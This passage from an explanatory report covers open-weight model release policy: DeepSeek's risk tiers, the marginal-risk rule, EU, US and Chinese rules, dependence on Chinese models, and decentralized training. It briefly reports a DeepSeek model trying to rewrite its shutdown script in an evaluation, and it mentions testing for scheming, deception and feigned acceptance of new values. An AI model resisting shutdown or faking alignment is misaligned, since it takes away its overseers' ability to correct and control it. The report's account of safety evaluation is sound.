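Defenders of tamper resistance accept some of this criticism. Tamirisa and colleagues write that a safeguard can eventually be circumvented, and that once someone breaks a model's defences, it stays vulnerable permanently. A developer therefore has to judge, before release, whether a safeguard will withstand methods and models that don't exist yet. Most developers do not seem to publish tests even against current methods. In March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had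 reported testing it against harmful fine-tuning before release.

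## What happens to open releases above a capability threshold?

Before OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers simulated a well-funded attacker by training the larger model to be as good as possible at biology and hacking. The company's paper on the tests, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), reports that the retrained model still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" level of danger in both fields. In biology, the retrained model was perhaps slightly ahead of existing open-weight models.

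OpenAI's "High" level is a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability or scale at which a developer or a law imposes extra conditions on release. gpt-oss fell below it, so OpenAI did not have to decide what to do with an open model above it. In December 2026, DeepSeek explained how it would make that kind of decision.

### DeepSeek's three tiers

On 3 December, DeepSeek posted a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risk. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026), a detailed account of the document, reports that DeepSeek still intends to publish open weights. But the company now approves downloadable weights separately from its website and API (the interface other software uses to access a model). A model approved for the hosted service does not automatically qualify for download (ChinaTechNews, *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI*, 2026).

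DeepSeek grades each model in four domains: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. It grades each domain separately, regardless of the model's overall ranking (赵, 2026, *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”*). Each grade depends on how the model compares with the strongest model anyone can download and the leading closed models.

| Tier | Ability in the domain | Conditions for publishing the weights |
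|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed ones | Analysis of red lines, safeguards, tests without guardrails, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | Committee approval, and an analysis that shows a documented safety margin below the red lines |

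Suppose the strongest open-weight model scores 60 on a hacking test and the leading closed model scores 80. A new DeepSeek model would be L1 if it scored 55, L2 if it scored 70 and L3 if it scored 82. A model that reaches L3 for hacking faces the strictest conditions even if it performs poorly on biology.

A red line marks a risk that DeepSeek will not accept. 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) reports that DeepSeek took its red lines from a framework by Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The framework defines each red line by where the model is deployed, who poses the threat and what the model enables them to do. If the remaining risk is too high, DeepSeek can postpone the release, release a different version or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

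For L2 models, DeepSeek prioritises safeguards that still work after release, which favours filtering the training data over filtering answers on a website. It must also consider a phased release.

Much depends on the committee's judgement, because DeepSeek has set no fixed numerical limits. The committee has at least seven members, drawn from teams that include management, law and product, and it can invite outside experts. ChinaTechNews reports that the staff who evaluate models must be independent of those who manage releases. The model card (the document that accompanies a release) must summarise the test results and the reasons for publishing, but DeepSeek has not promised to publish its full analysis of the safety margin for an L3 model. Outsiders may therefore learn that a margin exists but not how wide it is.

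刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, questions whether AI companies will keep voluntary commitments like DeepSeek's when safety conflicts with commercial interests. On 4 December, 观察者网 noticed that the policy document had disappeared from DeepSeek's website and had to rely on copies others had saved. It reported no explanation, so it is unclear whether DeepSeek has dropped the policy or is just correcting the file.

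If DeepSeek keeps the policy, it will probably affect few releases at first, because the best open-weight models still trail the closed ones by about three months. Hacking seems the most likely domain to reach L3 early because it draws on programming, where open models have come close to the leading closed model.

### Testing the weights people will download

When people use DeepSeek's website, the company can filter their requests and the model's answers. Those filters don't come with the weights, so DeepSeek leaves them out when it tests models intended for download. In an evaluation that DeepSeek commissioned from Concordia AI, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its shutdown script 40% of the time without the company's filters and 12% of the time with them.

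Switching off a filter is still a fairly weak test, because it leaves the model's trained refusals in place. Someone who downloads the weights can remove those refusals too, or train the model on dangerous material. OpenAI tested for this, but the published accounts of DeepSeek's policy don't describe any similar tests. So a model might look safer in DeepSeek's tests than it would be a month after release.

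Thinking Machines Lab tested the two open-weight models it released in 2026, Inkling and Inkling-Small, with a fine-tuning study that looked for the worst they could do. Its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes two other kinds of test. Company staff measured the models' dangerous knowledge, their ability to use it, and their responses to harmful requests in 17 languages. Four outside organisations also tested the models through early access, including FAR.AI, which looked for dangerous abilities in hacking and weapons, and Apollo Research, which looked for scheming and sabotage.

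The company concluded that the two models were unlikely to add materially to the risk from existing open-weight models. Besides new dangerous abilities, it considered whether Inkling's handling of images and audio, or the ease of customizing it, might make existing abilities easier to misuse. The concern about customization matters to anyone who wants a model with different values, because the features that make Inkling easy to retrain could count against releasing a more capable successor.

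Thinking Machines Lab considers both whether a model is safe and whether the world is ready for it. A model that finds flaws in hospital software is less dangerous once hospitals can find and patch those flaws themselves. The company therefore proposes to widen access in stages, which could include a monitored API, fine-tuning on its own machines and early access for vetted defenders. At each stage it would choose the most open option the evidence supports. Inkling was well short of the frontier, so its release did not test the harder parts of this plan.

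### The marginal-risk rule

Thinking Machines Lab's main test for Inkling was a version of the marginal-risk rule, under which a developer may release a model if doing so adds little to the danger from models already in circulation. In symbols, the marginal risk is

ΔR = R(with the release) − R(without it)

where R is the expected harm. Nobody can measure R directly, so developers usually compare the new model's scores on dangerous tasks with those of the best model that people can already download.

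The rule makes sense for a single release. If a criminal can already download a model that scores 60 for hacking, keeping back one that scores 58 protects almost nobody. But each release also changes what counts as already available. If developers agree that a new model may score at most 5 points above the best existing open model, each release could raise the limit for the next.

| Release | Best open model before | New model | Added by this release | Added in total |
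|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60 | 65 | 5 | 5 |
| Second | 65 | 70 | 5 | 10 |
| Third | 70 | 75 | 5 | 15 |
| Fourth | 75 | 80 | 5 | 20 |

After four releases that each follow the rule, anyone can download a model that scores 80, although the rule would have forbidden a direct jump from 60. A developer who ignores the rule speeds this up. If one company publishes a model that scores 78 at the start, everyone else may then release models that score up to 83, so the least cautious capable developer sets the limit for all of them.

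DeepSeek's tiers share part of this problem. If DeepSeek or a rival publishes a model that scores 70, a model that scores 68 drops from L2 to L1 and no longer needs the committee's approval. The L3 boundary moves too. When the leading closed model improves from 80 to 90, a model that scores 82 drops from L3 to L2, although it could do just as much damage to a hospital's computers as before. DeepSeek's policy partly addresses this by having its assessors record a model's cumulative contribution to risk as well as its marginal one. That will help only if the committee is willing to reject a model because of its cumulative contribution.

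The same rule can also halt releases. If all the leading developers stop publishing weights while the best open model scores 60, the limit stays at 65, however good their private models become. A company with a private model that scores 85 could raise the limit by publishing a model that scores 65, then one that scores 70, and so on, but it would have little reason to spend money on a series of outdated models. Under DeepSeek's policy, a pause among closed developers would have a similar effect, because it would hold the L3 boundary in place. Anthropic has postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, but that delay is too short to matter much here.

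### Thresholds at other companies

Other developers have set thresholds according to the harm a model could do. Under its February 2025 framework, Meta would not release a model that significantly helped with a catastrophic attack, and would stop developing one that could make such an attack possible. Amazon's framework from the same month has thresholds for weapons, hacking and automated AI research. Amazon promised that it would not deploy a model that crossed one of these unless adequate safeguards were in place. It has since released the weights of Ergo, so it presumably judged that model acceptable. Mistral and Amazon signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models in 2025, but Meta refused.

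Thresholds designed for closed models are hard to apply to open ones. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared developers' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that developers commit to protecting a model's weights from theft as the model approaches a dangerous level of ability. A developer can't protect weights from theft while offering them for download, so applying such a threshold to an open model is in effect a promise not to release it.

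Developers may instead try to make the model less dangerous. 观察者网 reports that Alibaba and Tencent recently announced measures to weaken their advanced models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, to reduce the risk of publishing weights. For people who want to change a model's values, that would be much better than losing access to it.

### Which laws can stop a release?

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on models that pose "systemic risk", and presumes that a model does so if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate of the total is

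C ≈ 6 · N · D

where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and D is the number of training tokens. By this estimate, Ai2's Olmo 3, with 32 billion parameters and 5.5 trillion tokens of pretraining, took about 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the threshold. A model that uses 104 billion parameters per token, as Kimi K3 does, would cross it after about 16 trillion tokens.

The table compares the Act with the two main American state laws.

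| Law | Which models | Main duties | Can it stop an open release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Above 10²⁵ operations, for the systemic-risk duties | Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | Above 10²⁶ operations | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report incidents within 15 days | Only through the developer's own framework |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Above 10²⁶ operations | Similar to California's, but with 72 hours to report incidents | Only through the developer's own framework |

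Open models below the EU AI Act's threshold are exempt from some of its documentation requirements. Above the threshold, they have the same safety duties as closed models. The European Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine a developer that refuses. A recall would do little once the weights are published, because the developer could take down only its own copies.

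The code of practice gives developers one way to meet these duties. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) illustrates a policy that draws mainly on the code. Its hypothetical developer releases a model only if it judges the risk acceptable, and its safeguards include filtering the training data and releasing the model in stages. The draft waives the duty to protect unreleased weights for a model less capable than one already available as open weights. This is marginal-risk reasoning again, since a thief would gain little from stealing a model worse than one they could download for free.

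The two state laws mainly require disclosure, and their full duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's legislature originally wanted to prohibit deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law dropped that ban. The laws can still make a voluntary limit binding. If a company's published framework rules out releasing a certain kind of model, California can fine the company for releasing it anyway. The company can avoid the fine by changing the framework first, if it publishes and explains the change.

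These laws are unlikely to affect people who retrain a model. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the retraining uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For a model at the EU threshold, that is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Fine-tuning a model the size of Kimi K3 on 100 million tokens, as a seminary might do to teach it the seminary's theology, would take about 6 × 10¹⁹ operations, less than 1/50,000 of that.

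### Banning weights by country

In July 2026, the United States debated whether to ban Chinese open weights. The report *Red Lines* (June 2026) gives the security argument. It counts at least seven Chinese developers that have released open-weight models with formidable abilities in areas such as coding and reasoning, and it describes Chinese advanced AI as a "serious and growing threat" to US national security.

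Unlike a capability threshold, a ban of this kind depends on who trained the model. It could keep an American school from using a small Chinese translation model while leaving an American model with far greater hacking ability available. Attackers abroad could still download the banned models' weights. The ban would do more to limit Americans who want to customize a model, since the largest base checkpoint known to be available, DeepSeek V4 Pro, is Chinese.

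### For and against tighter limits

The best argument for tighter limits is that a developer can't correct a mistake once it has published the weights. Suppose that safety tests have a 2% chance of missing a serious danger in any one release, and that the chances are independent. Over 20 releases, the probability of at least one such miss is

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%

Thinking Machines Lab cites Anthropic's report that Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, and wrote working attacks without human guidance. Few people would want petty criminals to have that ability before the systems' owners had fixed the flaws.

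DeepSeek argues that published weights let outsiders inspect a model, let users keep their data on their own machines and reduce dependence on any one provider. Defenders can also run and adapt the models themselves. Thinking Machines Lab adds that every model carries the assumptions and biases of the people who trained it, and that open weights let others see and revise them.

Opponents can also point out that withholding a model achieves little if another developer publishes an equally capable one a month later. This objection is strong when several developers have similarly capable models, but weaker when one model is well ahead of every open rival, because withholding it might give defenders many months to prepare.

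The value of delaying an open release by a few months depends on the hazard. Delaying a model that is good at hacking makes its eventual release safer, because software companies can use the time to patch the flaws it finds. Defenses against a new virus, such as vaccines and stockpiles, take years to prepare, so for biology it makes more sense to remove the dangerous knowledge from the model than to delay its release briefly. Thinking Machines Lab is exploring this approach but says it is still a research question.

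### Losing a model over an unrelated hazard

If a developer keeps a model's weights private because the model is good at hacking, a rabbinical college that only wants it to reason about Jewish law cannot download it either. No current threshold has an exception for people with harmless purposes, and it would be hard to write one, because anyone who downloads the weights can copy them and pass them on.

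The college could still use the hosted model with a careful prompt. If the developer offered fine-tuning as one of its stages, the college could also train its own values into the model while the developer kept the weights and checked for misuse. This would serve many communities well, though they would depend on the developer's terms, as Tinker's customers do. DeepSeek's policy, as reported, provides only for downloads and its own website and API.

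The college could also use an older or weaker open-weight model. A model from the previous year might be good enough for a tutor that discusses texts. A government that wants an agent to draft laws and manage budgets according to its own principles would lose much more, because the restricted models would be the best at that work.

Release conditions could also affect which checkpoints people get. Because a base checkpoint has few trained refusals, a developer worried about a red line might publish only the finished assistant. That would make it harder for others to build an assistant's character from scratch.

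Two of DeepSeek's four domains are closer to values than hacking and biology are. One is harmful manipulation, which covers persuading or deceiving people on a large scale. A missionary society or a political party may want a model that argues well for its beliefs, which takes some of the same skills as propaganda. If a developer withheld a future model because it was too persuasive, such groups would lose an ability they wanted. A developer also can't easily test in advance how persuasive a model will become after a party trains it on the party's best speeches.

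The other is loss of control. 赵's summary of the policy lists resistance to changes in a model's goals among the warning signs, along with deception and seeking power. This helps people who want to change a model's values, because a model that pretended to accept new values while keeping its old ones would be useless to them, and DeepSeek now has a reason to look for such behaviour before publishing the weights.

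### The floor set by past releases

Stricter policies and laws can affect only future releases. Even if every developer stopped publishing weights tomorrow, communities could keep retraining Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and thousands of smaller models as long as they had machines to run them.

That sets a minimum for what they can use, but the frontier would keep moving further ahead of it. If no better open model were released, the 93-day lag that Raschka measured in December 2026 would grow to 458 days a year later. Cheaper computing and better training methods would still improve what people could do with the old weights. Attackers would benefit too, so a model that looked safe at release could become more dangerous without any change to the published file.

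## How much depends on Chinese developers?

Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, which creates two separate problems for people who want to change a model's values. The first is that Chinese companies might stop publishing weights or attach worse terms to them. This might be the only concern for a university in Ohio. The second is that some groups, such as a newspaper in Taipei, might object to starting from a Chinese model at all, however many are available.

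### Shares of downloads and derivatives

According to The Decoder, the United States accounted for over 60% of downloads on Hugging Face at the end of 2022. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 leading open language models and found that Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads in the summer of 2025. By March 2026, Chinese models had been downloaded 1.15 billion times, American models 723 million times and European models 163 million times.

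Other counts also put Chinese models in a strong position. Lv (2026) cites Hugging Face's own download figure in *China’s AI Giants Embrace Open Weights, Putting Pressure on Closed-Source Rivals*. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) examined research papers, and *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted repositories of models with weakened refusals.

| What was counted | Chinese share | Source |
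|---|---|---|
| Downloads on Hugging Face, spring 2026 report | 41% | Lv |
| Downloads of leading language models, November 2023 to March 2026 | 56% | Lambert and Brand |
| New derivatives of those models, February 2026 | 70% | Lambert and Brand |
| Text generated by the most-used open models on OpenRouter, January 2026 | 73% | Lambert and Brand |
| Open-weight models in papers that use a single model family | 60.5% | *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* |
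| Repositories of uncensored models | 38% | *Uncensored Open-weight Models* |

The two download figures differ partly because Lambert and Brand left out image generators and other models that don't write text.

The dependence is mostly on Alibaba, whose Qwen models accounted for 69% of new derivatives in February 2026, so the other Chinese developers contributed almost nothing to the 70%. That month may have been unusual, because Alibaba had just released Qwen3.5, but Qwen's share had been at least 40% since May 2025. CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026) reports about 2.05 billion Qwen downloads on Hugging Face in 2026, compared with 418 million for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's. Alibaba told Fortune (2026) that Qwen has more than 300,000 derivatives, about twice as many as Hugging Face counted in the summer, perhaps because Alibaba included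 other platforms.

Most derivatives have nothing to do with values, but uncensored repositories are more relevant because their makers at least wanted to change how a model behaves. Chinese models were the base for 1% of new uncensored repositories in early 2024 and 55% in the second quarter of 2025, and the share has since stayed between 43% and 51%. Qwen made up 80% of the Chinese total. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* suggests that people choose Qwen because it is widely used, so they seem neither to seek out Chinese models nor to avoid them.

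These shares exaggerate the supply risk because they mostly reflect downloads of small models. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about 75% of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models had as many downloads as all the models from OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral, Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu (Z.ai) combined. Anyone can keep using those Qwen models whatever Alibaba does next. A change of policy by Alibaba or the Chinese government would mainly hurt people who need the next large model.

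### Who builds on them

Several well-known customized models started from Chinese weights.

| Customized model | Maker | Starting point | What the maker changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 1776 | Perplexity | DeepSeek-R1 | Answers on subjects censored in China |
| Hermes 4 14B | Nous Research | Qwen3 14B | The whole assistant |
| INTELLECT-3 | Prime Intellect | GLM-4.5-Air | The whole assistant |
| Composer 2 | Anysphere | A Moonshot base model | Programming |
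| Customer-support assistant | Airbnb | Qwen | Customer service |

The last two rows come from a joint investigation by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) summarises what the companies told the committees. Airbnb's assistant handles about 80,000 exchanges a day, and the company has paid Alibaba nothing. Anysphere sells Composer 2 inside its Cursor programming tool, and the public learned that it was built on a Chinese base model only after an independent developer identified it.

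The food delivery company DoorDash told the committees that it had deployed 25 Chinese model families on which it had spent at least $5,000 each. It estimated that replacing one of them, which was embedded in a larger system, could take six months, but that it could drop most of the others almost immediately.

Some dependence is harder to see, such as the use of Chinese models to generate some of the post-training data for Olmo 3, Hermes 4 and INTELLECT-3. A community that picks Olmo to avoid Chinese models is therefore still using a model trained partly on their output, although Ai2 tried to filter out political content.

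American models may also influence Chinese ones. The House chairmen cite federal findings that major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to collect the output of American models and copy their abilities. If so, Chinese models may have acquired some of the American models' manner as well as their abilities.

### Closed in spring, open in summer

In spring 2026, Chinese developers seemed to be releasing fewer open-weight models. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* reports that Alibaba offered Qwen3.6-Plus and Qwen3.5-Omni only as hosted services, and that Z.ai did the same with GLM-5-Turbo. ChinaTalk's explanation was that Chinese developers had raised less money than American ones and so needed revenue, which is hard to earn from a model that anyone can download. Gulf investors, for example, had put about $100 million into MiniMax and Zhipu, compared with about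 $15 billion into Anthropic and OpenAI. ChinaTalk expected Chinese companies to keep publishing weights, but for models somewhat behind their best.

Chinese developers did better over the summer. Moonshot released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, on 16 July, according to the investor Tunguz. Lv reports that on 13 August DeepSeek launched the official version of V4 Pro, and Alibaba published the weights of Qwen3.8, which has 2.4 trillion parameters. Qwen3.8 was the first model Alibaba had published from its top "Max" tier. DeepSeek's official version scored 62.7 on a programming test, up from 12.8 for the preview.

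Chinese developers have commercial reasons to publish their weights. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), based on conversations at a Shanghai conference in July, reports that Chinese customers pay little for text models, so developers depend increasingly on revenue from abroad. Lab leaders said the government was not pressing them to close their weights, and described Alibaba's more closed approach to certain models as a business decision. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, adds that open releases attract investors and staff. They also help developers that are short of chips and struggle to serve users while training the next model, because other companies can run the published weights on their own machines.

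Some of these motives may not last. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) describes the long-term prospects of the various business models as uncertain and finds no guarantee that government support will continue. DeepSeek may be able to publish models at a loss for longer than its rivals, because it is now partly state-owned and has no conventional business model.

Restrictive licences are a compromise between giving a model away and closing it. The House committees observe that new Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Kimi K3's terms for inference services are one example, and Z.ai's terms became stricter for very large companies between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. Such terms wouldn't affect a diocese that runs its own copy, but one that rents the model from a hosting company might have fewer hosts to choose from or pay more.

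The incentives of the leading American developers mostly favour closed weights, because they already have paying customers and a free copy of a flagship model would undercut the service they sell. Lv reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less than a seventh as much to use as Grok 4.6, a closed model released the same day. Companies that are behind have less to lose from releasing weights. In August Meta released the weights of Muse Glimmer and said it planned to do the same with its flagship, Muse Spark 1.2. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that American restrictions on training data were holding back domestic developers and that banning foreign open models would not fix this.

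### China's draft export rules

On 16 October 2026 China's government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft would restrict a model's weights and key checkpoints if the model took 10²⁶ operations to train, has 2 trillion parameters, or ranks among the top ten in the world.

AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describes several exceptions in the draft export controls. The controls don't cover technology already made public through open releases or academic papers, and exporters of open-source technology would get simpler licensing. The draft also excludes access through websites, apps and APIs, but this does little for value customization because such access doesn't let people retrain the weights.

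Kimi K3 exceeds the size limit by 0.8 trillion parameters, and Qwen3.8 exceeds it by 0.4 trillion. Their developers published the weights in the summer, so those weights should be exempt. A successor of the same size would need a licence. A base checkpoint of Kimi K3 probably would too, because Moonshot has never published one.

The limit on computation is much further off. A model like Kimi K3 would reach it only after about 160 trillion training tokens, ten times as many as it would take to reach the EU's threshold. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, is under the size limit, but a model like it could still fall under the rules if it ranked high enough. A developer can plan for a limit on parameters, but a model's rank also depends on what rivals release.

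Developers had to start registering certain overseas transfers at once, while the draft was still open for comment. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) cites a social media account affiliated with state television, which announced on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open releases and overseas licensing. The account also described licences for open-source releases as automatic. The interim system did not stop Moonshot from publishing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open model so far, on 4 November, nineteen days after the draft appeared. The comment period ended on 15 November, and Beijing does not seem to have issued a final list by early December.

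If the final rules keep automatic licences, they will add little more than paperwork, but they would also create a step at which the ministry could refuse a licence. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* reports that officials had been discussing restrictions with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu since June. The options ranged from light registration to keeping the most capable future models in China, and the October draft is nearer the lenient end. Gradient Flow advises against assuming that every new Chinese model will be available to download worldwide, and recommends having a backup.

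In August, Webster thought cyberattacks on Chinese interests were more likely to make Beijing stricter than fear of dissidents with downloaded models, since the state already monitors the platforms where people would organise. Evidence for his view has since grown. The House committees report that in September an American developer found Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattacks by itself, about as well as Claude Mythos Preview. When China's commerce ministry announced the draft in October, it listed generating malicious software among the misuses it wanted to prevent.

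### What Washington might do to the supply

The House chairmen's report, published on 20 November 2026, compares Chinese models to the Huawei and ZTE equipment that American carriers bought because it was cheap and that Congress later spent $5 billion to replace. Its twelve recommendations include keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and requiring an "AI bill of materials" that shows buyers which models a product contains (Smalley, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). It also calls for a national effort to build American open-weight models.

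None of these proposals would remove weights from the internet. They would mainly reduce demand from organisations that deal with the government. A Catholic university with a federal research contract might have to keep a retrained Qwen model out of that project, but its theology department could go on using it. Much would depend on how the rules treated derivatives. The chairmen object specifically to models that companies have adapted and renamed, so a rule based on their objections would probably cover INTELLECT-3, even though an American company redid all of its post-training. A bill of materials, however, would help customizers, who often can't tell what a model descends from.

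An American rule on chips could do more to limit supply. Since 19 November, it has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, including data centres outside China (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, November 2026). Graylin and colleagues found that Chinese developers still train their best models largely on Nvidia-class hardware rented through partners abroad, because Huawei's chips are about two generations behind.

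*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026) cites unnamed sources who say Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely. If no other developer released a better open-weight model in the meantime, the best one would fall more than a year behind closed models between releases.

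Graylin argues that Chinese developers have become good at working around shortages, so each new restriction has less effect. If Webster is right that scarce chips encourage open releases, tighter controls might lead to fewer Chinese models without making the remaining ones more closed.

### What a Chinese model passes on

The models' Chinese origin would still draw objections even if the supply were secure. Webster writes that Chinese models have "some degree of political discipline" built into their weights. According to Graylin and colleagues, Chinese regulators care mainly about whether AI output complies with state content rules, so developers have a strong reason to train their models to comply.

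*InfoOps Bench* found that Chinese models differ in how much they reflect Beijing's censorship and political positions. How much of this remains after retraining depends on what the customizer targets. Perplexity's retraining stopped R1 from avoiding censored subjects, at least until the model was compressed, whereas refusal ablation left much of Beijing's position on Taiwan in Qwen's answers.

Most people who customize a model have no reason to think about Taiwan. If a Baptist publisher retrains Qwen as a tutor, using examples about scripture and family life, the training probably won't change how the model answers questions about Chinese politics. A pupil who asks about Taiwan may then get the Chinese government's wording. The publisher could fix this with a short instruction or a few hundred more examples, but only if someone thinks to test the tutor on Taiwan before pupils use it.

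Political training can also affect skills. The committees cite researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics (Bot Mutiny, *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says*, 2026). A Tibetan cultural association that uses a Chinese model to build its website should therefore have someone check the code, even if it has no interest in the model's opinions.

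Using models from non-Chinese developers doesn't entirely avoid the slant, since even Nvidia's Nemotron tended to accept that Taiwan is part of the PRC when Ko asked in Simplified characters. American models also have political and moral leanings, which an American customizer may find harder to notice.

### Starting from somewhere else

In early December 2026, users who insisted on an American model gave up less than the download shares suggest. By Raschka's measure, avoiding Chinese models meant accepting a lag of 84 days, the gap between Amazon's Ergo and Kimi K3.1 Pro. The gap had been larger a few weeks earlier. In the latest ranking available to the House committees, which predated Ergo, the best American open-weight model placed tenth, behind six Chinese ones.

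The other large alternatives are Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling and Mistral's Large 4. Inkling has 975 billion parameters and a permissive Apache 2.0 licence, according to Tunguz, but the company also has an acceptable-use policy that covers modified versions. The model was well short of the frontier when it came out in July. Large 4 has about a trillion parameters, according to *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (The Next Web, October 2026). It would suit a European ministry that wants to depend on neither the US nor China. But few people have built on Mistral's models lately. Europe's share of new derivatives fell from 58% in January 2024 to 4% in February 2026.

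Below that size, the American models are popular. Lambert and Brand compared each model's downloads with a target for its size and age. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super had 17 to 20 times their target downloads, while DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM 4.7 fell well short of theirs. Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma each still accounted for about a tenth of new derivatives despite few new releases. Hugging Face counted 82,506 derivatives of Google's models, according to Constellation Research. A school that wants a model for a single graphics card could use Gemma 4, which has an Apache 2.0 licence and plenty of tools and examples made for it.

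Dependence on Chinese developers is harder to avoid for anyone who wants to shape the whole character of a very large assistant. DeepSeek V4 Pro is still the largest model known to come with a base checkpoint, and the largest Western one, Mistral Large 3, has less than half as many parameters. If Chinese developers stopped publishing models, a government that wanted to shape such an assistant would have to start from a smaller base model or retrain someone else's finished assistant.

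A community that is forced to switch models will find it easier if it has kept everything it used to train the old one, including the constitution, the example answers and the test cases. Maiya and colleagues used the same constitution to give models from Meta, Alibaba and Google similar characters, so a seminary that started with Alibaba's Qwen could probably do much the same with Google's Gemma. It would have to pay for another training run, and its teachers would have to read the new model's answers as carefully as they read the old one's.

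## Could communities pretrain their own models?

A community that doesn't want to depend on Alibaba, Google or any other company could try to train a model from scratch. Ai2's Olmo 3 shows that organizations other than the largest technology firms can pretrain modest models, although *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026), a survey of training on small devices, describes pretraining as affordable only to those firms. But Ai2 had a cluster of 1,024 accelerators, which few communities could rent. Communities might instead pool machines in many places over the internet.

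### Training with few exchanges

When many accelerators train one model, each usually works on its own share of a batch, and they all exchange gradients before the next step. In a data centre this happens several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. Internet links are 100 to 1,000 times slower than those inside a data centre, according to Pluralis Research's *Decentralized Training Looms*. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that ordinary training of a 671-billion-parameter model over typical home connections would take about 5,000 years.

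Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, proposed a way to avoid most of these exchanges. One round goes as follows:

1. Every site starts with the same weights.
2. Each site trains its own copy on its own share of the data for H steps, without contacting the others.
3. Each site subtracts its new weights from the old ones and sends the difference.
4. The software averages the differences.
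5. A second optimizer, called the outer optimizer, uses the average to update the shared weights, and the next round begins.

In symbols, with k sites,

Δ = (1/k) · Σ (θ_old − θ_i)

θ_new = OuterOpt(θ_old, Δ)

where θ_i is the set of weights at site i after its H steps. The simplest outer optimizer subtracts αΔ from the old weights. If one weight starts at 1.00 and three sites finish with 0.90, 0.94 and 0.98, the differences are 0.10, 0.06 and 0.02, with an average of 0.06. With α = 1 the new weight is 0.94, the plain average of the three. With α = 0.5 it is 0.97. Douillard and colleagues got their best results with momentum, which carries part of the earlier rounds' changes forward.

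In one experiment, eight simulated sites jointly trained a 150-million-parameter model, exchanging their weight changes only every 500 steps. The model reached a perplexity of 15.02 (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better). Conventional training with the same data and computation reached 15.30 and needed 500 times as much communication. Exchanging every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by only 2.9%.

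These models had at most 400 million parameters. Later work cited by Epoch AI found that training across eight sites instead of one was equivalent to losing a third of the computation. If that trend continued, a run with 10,000 sites would need six times as much computation as a run at one site.

Newer methods also compress the differences. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model whose contributors exchanged differences every 30 steps. In each block of 4,096 numbers, a contributor sent only the 64 largest, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. The contributor saved the rest and added most of it to the next round's difference, so small but persistent changes were eventually sent.

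The table shows estimates of how much data one site would upload over 30 steps, with 32 bits per number where there is no compression. The times are based on the run's stated upload limit of 110 megabits per second.

| What the site sends | Data | Upload time |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, after every step | 8,640 GB | 7.3 days |
| Everything, once | 288 GB | 5.8 hours |
| The compressed difference, once | 2 GB | 2.4 minutes |

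Together, the two savings reduce the traffic by a factor of about 4,400. Lidin and colleagues report that each round had 20 minutes of training and 70 seconds of communication, so the accelerators were busy about 94.5% of the time. A 2-gigabyte upload at the stated limit would take longer than 70 seconds, so probably either some connections were faster or part of the transfer overlapped with other work.

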